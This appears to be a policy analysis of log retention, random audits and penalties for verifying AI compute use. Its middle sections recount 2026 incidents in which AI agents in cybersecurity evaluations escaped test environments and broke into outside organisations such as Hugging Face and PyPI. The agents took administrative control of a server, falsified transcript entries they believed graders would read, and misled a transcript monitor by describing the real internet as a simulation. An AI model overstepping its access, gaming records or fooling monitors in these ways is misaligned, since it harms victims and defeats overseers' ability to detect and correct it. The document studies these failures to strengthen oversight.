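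OMB distinguishes monitoring from investigation, which partly addresses the objection about unread logs. Monitoring needs recent logs that software can search immediately. An investigation can wait while someone retrieves older logs from an archive, and it may be the first time anyone reads them, as it was when AI companies searched stored logs in 2026 for incidents caused by their own agents. An archive can therefore be worth keeping even if nobody opens it for a year, provided it is cheap and complete.

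At the 144 kilobytes per chip per day calculated earlier, usage metadata for 100,000 AI chips would take up about 14 gigabytes a day, almost 5,000 times less than the 70 terabytes that one federal agency expected to log. The agencies' experience is a much better argument against long retention of workload content than of metadata, since few inspectors would have time to read that content.

It is harder to guarantee that an archive is complete than that it is cheap, because an operator may not notice a fault in an archive that nobody uses. If a cluster's logs accidentally stopped recording half of its chips in January, and an inspector first asked for the logs in November, ten months of evidence about those chips would be missing. As part of the level agencies must reach, OMB now requires them to hash their logs regularly. But a hash cannot show that a log was complete when it was hashed,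 so an operator would also have to compare the number of chips in the log with the number in the building.

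## AI laboratory breaches of 2026 found in stored logs

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to discover from their own stored records that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the known cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a company has a model attack purpose-built targets to measure how dangerous it could be. Each evaluation run produces a transcript of the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. Transcripts are workload content. They show what a model did, but not which chips it ran on. These incidents are among the few sources of evidence about how long an AI company can overlook a violation it caused.

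### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, and four of the six runs had hit the same one.

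The models could reach the internet because of a configuration mistake in test environments built by Irregular, an outside contractor. Neither company knew about the open connection until the search, by which time the earliest incident, from April, was 84 to 113 days old. Anthropic tried to notify all three victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected anything. In September, Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

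One incident did trigger automatic defences outside Anthropic. A Claude model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems ran it before PyPI removed it within an hour. Apparently nobody traced the package to Anthropic until the company found the incident in the transcripts and told PyPI.

The evidence survived because Anthropic "generally" stores the transcripts of its benchmark evaluations, though it did not say for how long. Network logs also existed, since the company conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Most of the archive was therefore unread, which is the usual complaint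 about long retention. But once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found three incidents in a day that nobody had suspected.

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic used AI agents, models that carry out a task step by step with software tools, to select the transcripts for its July search. The agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was preparing an independent review. They included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 and was between 182 and 242 days old when found.

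The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The delay between July and August shows why the scope of a freeze matters. On 23 July, the January incident was between 173 and 203 days old. If Anthropic had been deleting transcripts after 180 days, suspending all deletion on the first day of its review would have saved the transcript of a break-in on or after 24 January. Freezing only the 141,006 runs it was searching would not have saved it, whatever the date in January, because the run was not among them.

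Keeping the transcripts also let Anthropic correct its account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, because Claude kept calling the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. For the September assessment, researchers took the results the PyPI model had received and showed them one at a time to other copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model from points in the middle of the run, changed the evidence it saw and observed whether it still went ahead.

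Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company's July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. Microsoft had no logs from 2021, so it could not test its explanation of how the signing key was stolen in the same way. Anthropic's experiments required a nearly complete transcript and a working copy of the model, so a rule that preserved transcripts but let a company delete the model would have prevented some of them.

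The assessment also reports that one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI run, because the model's explanations led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without those explanations, it flagged about half. A company that stored only a model's own account of its work to save space would be keeping the most misleading part of the record.

### How Hugging Face's attackers came to light

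Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help. It locked out the remaining intruders on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. Nobody identified the intruders as OpenAI's agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in, which OpenAI dates to 11 July.

On 19 July, an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network prompted the company to investigate. Staff preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match depended on records at both companies. Both wanted the answer, so they exchanged the information within a day, without the chain of legal orders that a criminal investigation might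 have needed.

OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a server meant only to supply them with software packages. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use brought the server down, responders found that someone had taken administrative control of it. They took the server offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

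The freeze on 5 July, prompted by an outage, came before anyone had a reason to connect the server with Hugging Face. The earliest known file that an agent had written to the server dated from 20 April. Under a 90-day retention window, the 5 July freeze would have saved the record of that file, which was then 76 days old. A freeze on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its role in the attack, would have come a day too late.

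### What the outside reviewers could reconstruct

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

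The records were good but incomplete. Most transcripts lacked small parts, partly because the agents' isolated work environments had reset during the run, and an unknown share seemed to stop early. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the reviewers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times. The reviewers think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

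The reviewers had only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a fresh server. OpenAI told them that the move had erased all messages on the old board, but it wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage, and it quoted a message from 12 May. Perhaps the erasure affected only the running system, in which case some older messages survived but the reviewers did not work with them.

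Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, using a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board. To check the result, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An inspector of compute records could run a similar check by picking entries from a cloud provider's bills and asking the developer for the matching workload logs.

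The agents had tampered with some of the records. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the software scoring the evaluation would read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. The reviewers saw agents try to delete or change messages but did not see any succeed. They could not rule out that some had, because by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board.

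Neither retention rule protects against this kind of falsification. If an agent wrote a false entry before the log was hashed, the commitment would only preserve it. A safer design would record the agent's commands outside the environment it controls, as the proposed network taps would for a data centre's traffic.

Reading an archive can cost far more than storing it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models in six days on site, partly for experiments. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes noticed late. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged a million tokens of two bytes each, they would fill about 960 terabytes, or roughly $20,000 worth of hard disks at the price used earlier.

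### The lags, and what shorter windows would have lost

Little is known about two more cases beyond their dates. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was active on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. An incident in a May test of Google's Gemini model was confirmed in September. These dates do not show who noticed either incident or from which records.

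The next table compares each lag with baseline windows of 30, 90 and 180 days, assuming the company froze its records when the case came to light. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible lags.

| Incident | Happened | Came to light | Lag in days | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182–242 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
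| Google's Gemini test | May | September | 93–152 | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Earliest of the incidents Anthropic found in July | April | 23 July | 84–113 | Lost | Kept if on or after 24 April | Kept |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44–74 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A 30-day window would have saved the records in one of the five cases, the one in which the victim itself had noticed the attack. A 90-day window would have saved them in two or three cases, and a 180-day window in four. The Gemini row may be too pessimistic, because Google could have known about the incident and secured the records well before September.

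The April result depended on luck. Anthropic began its review because of a competitor's disclosure, which followed an attack unrelated to Claude. If that disclosure had come three months later and the review had begun on 23 October, a 180-day window would have kept the April transcripts only from the 26th onwards.

Victims learn of a breach later than the company does, and their own logs keep ageing until someone tells them. The organisation that Claude broke into in April could not have heard from Anthropic until at least 88 days after the intrusion, and may not have heard until 117 days after it. The Australian government heard after 84 days. If the portal's operators kept their logs for 90 days, they had six days left to preserve them. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report the incident after learning of it, which used up part of that 90-day period.

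### How far the cases carry over to compute rules

Five cases are far too few to estimate the distribution of lags, and the sample is biased because a search of stored transcripts cannot find incidents whose transcripts a company had already deleted. Anthropic's statement that it found no other case of similar severity applies only to the records it searched, which included "many" of its evaluations outside cybersecurity rather than all of them.

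This bias makes short windows look better than they are. If companies delete records after R days and find violations only by searching the records they still have, the share of discovered cases with a lag of x days or less is F(x)/F(R), which is larger than the true share, F(x). On the invented long-tailed curve used earlier, where F(R) = R/(R + 90), half of all violations have a lag of 90 days or less. Among those found in a one-year archive, the share would be 62%. A regulator relying on discovered cases would overestimate how often a 90-day window could preserve the relevant records.

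The companies also had less to hide than a developer that had knowingly broken a rule. The break-ins were accidents, and Anthropic searched for its own without being forced to. OpenAI let outsiders read unredacted transcripts, although it could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that concern about deterring other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording, though they stand by their conclusions. A developer that had secretly trained a forbidden model could have let the transcripts expire.

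Ordinary chip records would have been little help in these cases. The seven Claude runs that led to break-ins each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an attack on a real company looks the same in a billing system as an attack on a practice target. Records of outgoing connections would have been more useful, since Anthropic's broad search began by looking for network addresses. But that step flagged 9.2 million transcripts, so identifying the seven runs still required the transcripts' content. A forbidden training run would leave different evidence, mainly allocation logs and checkpoints, which a company may delete on another schedule.

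Anthropic ran these evaluations on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, which favours keeping some workload content for longer. A law could require companies to keep the transcripts of their own tests without collecting anyone's private conversations, avoiding the main objection to storing content, which is that it exposes customers. The archive would still be sensitive. Four of the Claude runs had extracted credentials and several hundred rows of a victim's data, and Anthropic initially withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

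### What the companies have changed

The changes since July are mainly meant to shorten the detection lag. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its after-the-fact transcript checks to most other internal work by its most advanced models. It asked outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to continuously monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network activity. Its published practices for these evaluators include no retention period for the resulting logs.

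OpenAI is introducing the same minimum monitoring across its research systems, covering access rights and network traffic, and has extended automated reading of its models' reasoning to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI's list of monitoring measures nor Anthropic's includes a storage period.

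A 30-day retention window is more than enough if monitors catch violations within minutes. But monitors miss violations they don't recognise, and Anthropic found that its existing monitor for reviewing transcripts would probably have missed the PyPI incident. The company is working to make that monitor harder to mislead, but any violation that gets past it can be found later only from the stored transcript.

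METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. A register of such incidents would take up little space. If each entry gave the date of the incident, the date of discovery and any missing records, the register could eventually provide the data on delays in discovery that a regulator would need to choose a retention period.

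Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from this investigation and covered the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

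Regulators do not appear to have set a storage period for evaluation transcripts since the incidents. The US government's logging rule of May 2026 applies to federal agencies, not AI companies. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum covers the logs of high-risk systems and would not normally apply to tests of an unreleased model. Anthropic still had its January 2026 transcripts in August because it had chosen to keep them, and it remains free to stop keeping such records.

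## Random audits and penalties for missing records

The break-ins of 2026 were accidents, but a developer that breaks a rule on purpose can plan around the deletion schedule. If its logs expire after 30 days, it only needs to avoid suspicion for 30 days after it last uses the chips. It can limit the project to a few trusted engineers, hold back the model until the logs are deleted, and then present it as the product of earlier, lawful work. This is the most serious objection to relying on event-triggered preservation alone. A verifier could respond with random audits, penalties for missing records, or freezes that start automatically.

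### How a short window weakens deterrence

Let p be the probability that the verifier catches and proves a violation, D the penalty and G the gain. A developer that weighs only these has no reason to break the rule if pD > G. If it also loses the gain when caught, the condition becomes p(G + D) > G, which is easier to meet. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a mathematical study of inspectors and offenders, uses the second condition, in which only an offender who escapes keeps the gain.

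If the penalty is three times the gain, p must exceed 25% under the easier condition and 33% under the stricter one. The stricter condition suits AI better because, according to Shavit, people can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on consumer chips, so a verifier may fine the developer without recovering the model.

Under event-triggered preservation, p can't be much higher than F(R), the share of violations whose records still exist when someone freezes them. The smallest penalty that deters is therefore about G/F(R). The next table applies this to the invented lag curves used earlier.

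| Baseline window | Penalty needed, exponential lags | Penalty needed, long-tailed lags |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 19 times the gain | 14 times |
| 30 days | 4.8 times | 4 times |
| 180 days | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 365 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

A fine of 19 times the gain could exceed everything the company owns, and no court can impose one on a rival government. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that a surviving record always proves the violation and that the lag is random. If the developer can reliably avoid suspicion until the window closes, p is zero, and no fine is large enough to deter the violation.

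### Audits that need no suspicion

Random audits make it less useful to wait for records to be deleted, because the verifier checks them while they still exist, whether or not anything looks wrong. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the US executive order nor the proposed EU AI Act set out a practical system of randomised spot-checks.

A developer can still exploit a predictable number of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies a game devised by the mathematician Dresher, in which the inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover and the violator can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit in two months, and the violator gains one unit by escaping and loses one if the inspector visits in the month of the violation. After a visit in the first month, the violator can safely cheat in the second. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month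 with probability one third, and the violator still gains a third of a unit on average. If the inspector instead tosses a coin each month to decide whether to visit, the average number of visits is the same, but the violator's expected gain falls to zero.

Stored records help the inspector further, because a visit at the end of the second month would catch a violation in either month if the records of both survived. If records are kept for 30 days, a visit every 30 days covers every day, even if the developer knows the dates in advance. The auditor's choice of records must still stay secret.

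If a share f of the recorded workloads breaks the rule and an auditor checks n of them at random, all n checks miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one bad workload is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance takes about 3/f checks, which is 300 if 1% of workloads break the rule and 3,000 if 0.1% do. The total number of workloads hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

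*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI fine-tuning and use, gives a smaller example. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of a computation are bad and the client checks ten, the chance of detection is about 65%. Under the stricter condition above, that chance would deter anyone facing a penalty of more than about 1.5 times the gain.

The chance that a random audit catches a forbidden training run depends heavily on what counts as one workload. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs in a quarter, and one of them is a forbidden training run that uses a tenth of the chip-hours. Sampling 300 jobs at random gives an auditor a 0.03% chance of picking that run, while sampling only 29 chip-hours gives a 95% chance. Auditors looking for large training runs should therefore sample chip-hours, or the chips themselves.

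In 2023, Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 chips, they would have to examine about 24,300 to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 770 to catch a run of 10^25 operations. To catch runs of the larger size anywhere in the world, Shavit assumed a stock of ten million faster chips and estimated 232,000 inspections a year, which might take 232 inspectors. The number of inspections needed grows with the stock of chips.

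Shavit found that spreading a training run over more time and fewer chips raised a developer's chance of escaping detection only slightly, by less than 5%, because inspectors would sample each chip more often during the longer run. However, the calculation applies only to runs at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there.

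### When a check gives the wrong answer

The sampling formula assumes that every workload is recorded and that every check recognises a violation, but checks on training are less reliable. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights. If the starting point and other settings are missing, an auditor can't repeat the run and look for an exact match. The auditor has to judge instead whether the result looks like something the declared procedure would have produced, so a check can accept a cheat or reject an honest developer.

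If a check recognises a bad workload with probability d, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. When bad workloads make up 1% of the total, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one if d is 100%, but only a 78% chance if d is 50%. Honest workloads can also fail the check. If 1% of them do, an auditor who makes 300 checks at a completely honest company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The auditor must then repeat failed checks by another method or compare the number of failures with the number expected from false alarms, which takes a larger sample.

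Some violations are designed to affect few records. Baker and colleagues describe a developer that joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one run, so that only the joins are false. With one false join among 10,000 recorded segments, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. They recommend checking every segment instead, using a test that takes little compute, which is possible only if the developer has kept all the segments.

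### Making a missing record a breach

A developer might destroy an incriminating record before the auditor asks for it. Commitments expose this, because the verifier holds a hash of a record that the developer can no longer produce. The rules could then treat the missing record as a breach, without requiring proof of what it contained or why it disappeared. US federal courts are more cautious. Under Rule 37(e), they may presume that lost electronic data were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

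The penalty for a missing record has to be at least as large as the penalty for the violation it could hide. If a forbidden run brings a $500 million fine and a missing record brings a $50 million fine, a guilty developer saves $450 million by deleting the evidence. Even a severe penalty stops protecting a record once the required storage period ends.

Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model agreement requires a state to account for all the nuclear material under inspection in a way that lets the agency verify that none has gone into weapons. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, if inspectors have not completed every required check on the most likely routes for diverting material, they count that part of the inspection goal as not attained.

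The IAEA reports an inability to verify, "owing to technical or other circumstances", to its governing board and the UN Security Council, just as it reports suspected non-compliance. That puts pressure on the state to explain the gap, but governments still have to decide what it means. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022), there had been only six cases of non-compliance by then.

Refusing an inspection is easier to judge than a gap in the records. Shavit would treat refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. Baker and colleagues note that there is a similar presumption in nuclear practice, and suggest that an AI agreement could also make refusal a procedural breach. The verifier could then act without proving that a secret run took place.

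The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when findings are ambiguous. Nuclear inspectors often respond by measuring a facility's entire stock again, which is slow and expensive but can settle the matter. AI inspectors can recount the chips but can't measure what those chips computed in the past. A strict presumption about missing records would have to make up for the lack of the kind of evidence nuclear inspectors can usually recover.

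Honest companies lose records too. Suppose an operator loses one record in 10,000 through disk failures, and the verifier asks for 3,000 a year. Each year, about 26% of such operators would be missing at least one requested record, and a rule that punished every gap severely would punish all of them. If the verifier allowed three missing records a year, an honest operator would exceed the allowance less than once in a thousand years, and one that had deleted 1% of its records would almost certainly exceed it. But an operator that had deleted 0.1% would still have about a 65% chance of staying within the allowance.

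A better remedy is a second copy in another building. If the two copies fail independently, the operator loses both for only one record in 100 million, and storage is cheap enough that this is a reasonable demand for most records. Software faults can still damage both copies. The verifier can look at which records are missing, since disk failures don't usually affect only one customer's records from one week. It can also treat a fault that the operator reported at once more leniently than a gap found during an audit.

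### Freezes that start automatically

A verifier could also keep the short window but freeze records on much weaker evidence, such as an odd power reading, a complaint or an incident at another company. A mistaken quick freeze does limited harm because it discloses nothing.

This works best while a run is under way. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter monitoring a data centre whose operator tried to disguise training. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If real data centres behave like the simulation, a freeze could start within a day or two, and even a one-week retention window would save the run's first records.

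Freezes remain exceptional only if false alarms are rare. If a verifier tested 100 data centres every day with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would have about 37 false alarms a year. If each one froze a site's logs for 90 days, the average data centre would be under a mistaken freeze up to 9% of the time. A test run every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce nearly three false alarms a day at each site, keeping its logs frozen permanently.

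*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a method that compares the electric current feeding a chip with recordings of declared work. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, not that it is training. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time, so an operator that forgot to declare a climate model would face an almost continuous freeze. When a small share of training was mixed into the recordings that set the alarm threshold, detection of an undisguised training run fell to zero. A verifier should therefore not rely on recordings supplied by the operator without checking them.

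Incidents at other companies could have been useful triggers in 2026. If OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had frozen evaluation records at every leading laboratory, a 90-day window would have saved the records of Google's May test, which were then 51 to 81 days old. Those records might have been lost if Google froze them only in September. But five evenly spaced incidents a year would be enough to make 90-day freezes continuous. The rule would then amount to blanket retention, with gaps whenever the industry went a few months without an incident.

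### Finished runs and unrecorded chips

The three measures protect against different violations.

| Measure | Run still under way | Finished run | Chips outside the recording system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Good chance of detection if auditors sample chip-hours | Works only while the records last | No protection |
| Penalty for a missing record | Discourages deletion during the run | Works until the storage period ends | No protection, because no commitment exists |
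| Automatic freeze | Can save nearly all the records if the alarm is quick | Saves whatever the window still holds | Nothing to freeze, though a complaint may reveal the chips |

The last column shows a serious weakness. If the forbidden run took place elsewhere, f is zero among the recorded workloads, and no number of checks on them will find it. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Better audits of declared data centres could push violations into hidden ones.

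Finding hidden chips depends on other kinds of evidence, especially reports from people. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, and chip and electricity suppliers among those who might know about an undeclared cluster. They also propose that staff regularly visit a building the verifier controls, so that an employer can't tell which of them has reported something. Keeping records longer at declared sites would not create records at the hidden one, but delivery and financial records elsewhere might help confirm a report.

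### Screening old records again

Random audits and automatic alarms catch only what auditors know how to look for at the time. Storing records for longer can partly overcome this limit. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs securely until analysts have better ways of checking them, so a developer planning a long violation would have to evade future software as well as the current version. If today's check recognises 10% of bad workloads and 1% of workloads are bad, checking 300 workloads gives a 26% chance of finding a bad one. A later check that recognised 90% would raise the chance to 93%, but only if the old records still existed. Anthropic's review of stored transcripts in 2026 showed that later checks can find more in old records within months.

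Delayed discovery deters violations less than immediate discovery. A company that discounts future losses by 10% a year would treat a fine five years away as worth about 62% of its face value, and the executives responsible may have left by then. Repeated screening also produces more false alarms. Software that wrongly flags 0.1% of workloads would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million old ones. An agreement would also need to limit searches to violations of rules that applied when the work took place, or the archive could be used to punish conduct that was lawful at the time.

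Whistleblowers are a stronger reason to keep old records, because they can tell investigators where to look. If an engineer names a cluster and a month, an otherwise unremarkable allocation log becomes useful evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation, to discourage false ones. If the logs have expired, an honest engineer might receive nothing, and would have less reason to risk speaking.

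One compromise would be to delete most workload content on a short schedule but keep the random audit samples for years. Suppose auditors sample 3,000 chip-hours a year at a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the operator stores the workload content needed to check each one. A forbidden run that used a tenth of the chips for three months would leave about 75 samples that later software could examine or a whistleblower could help interpret. A break-in that occupied eight chips for 34 hours would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving any sample.
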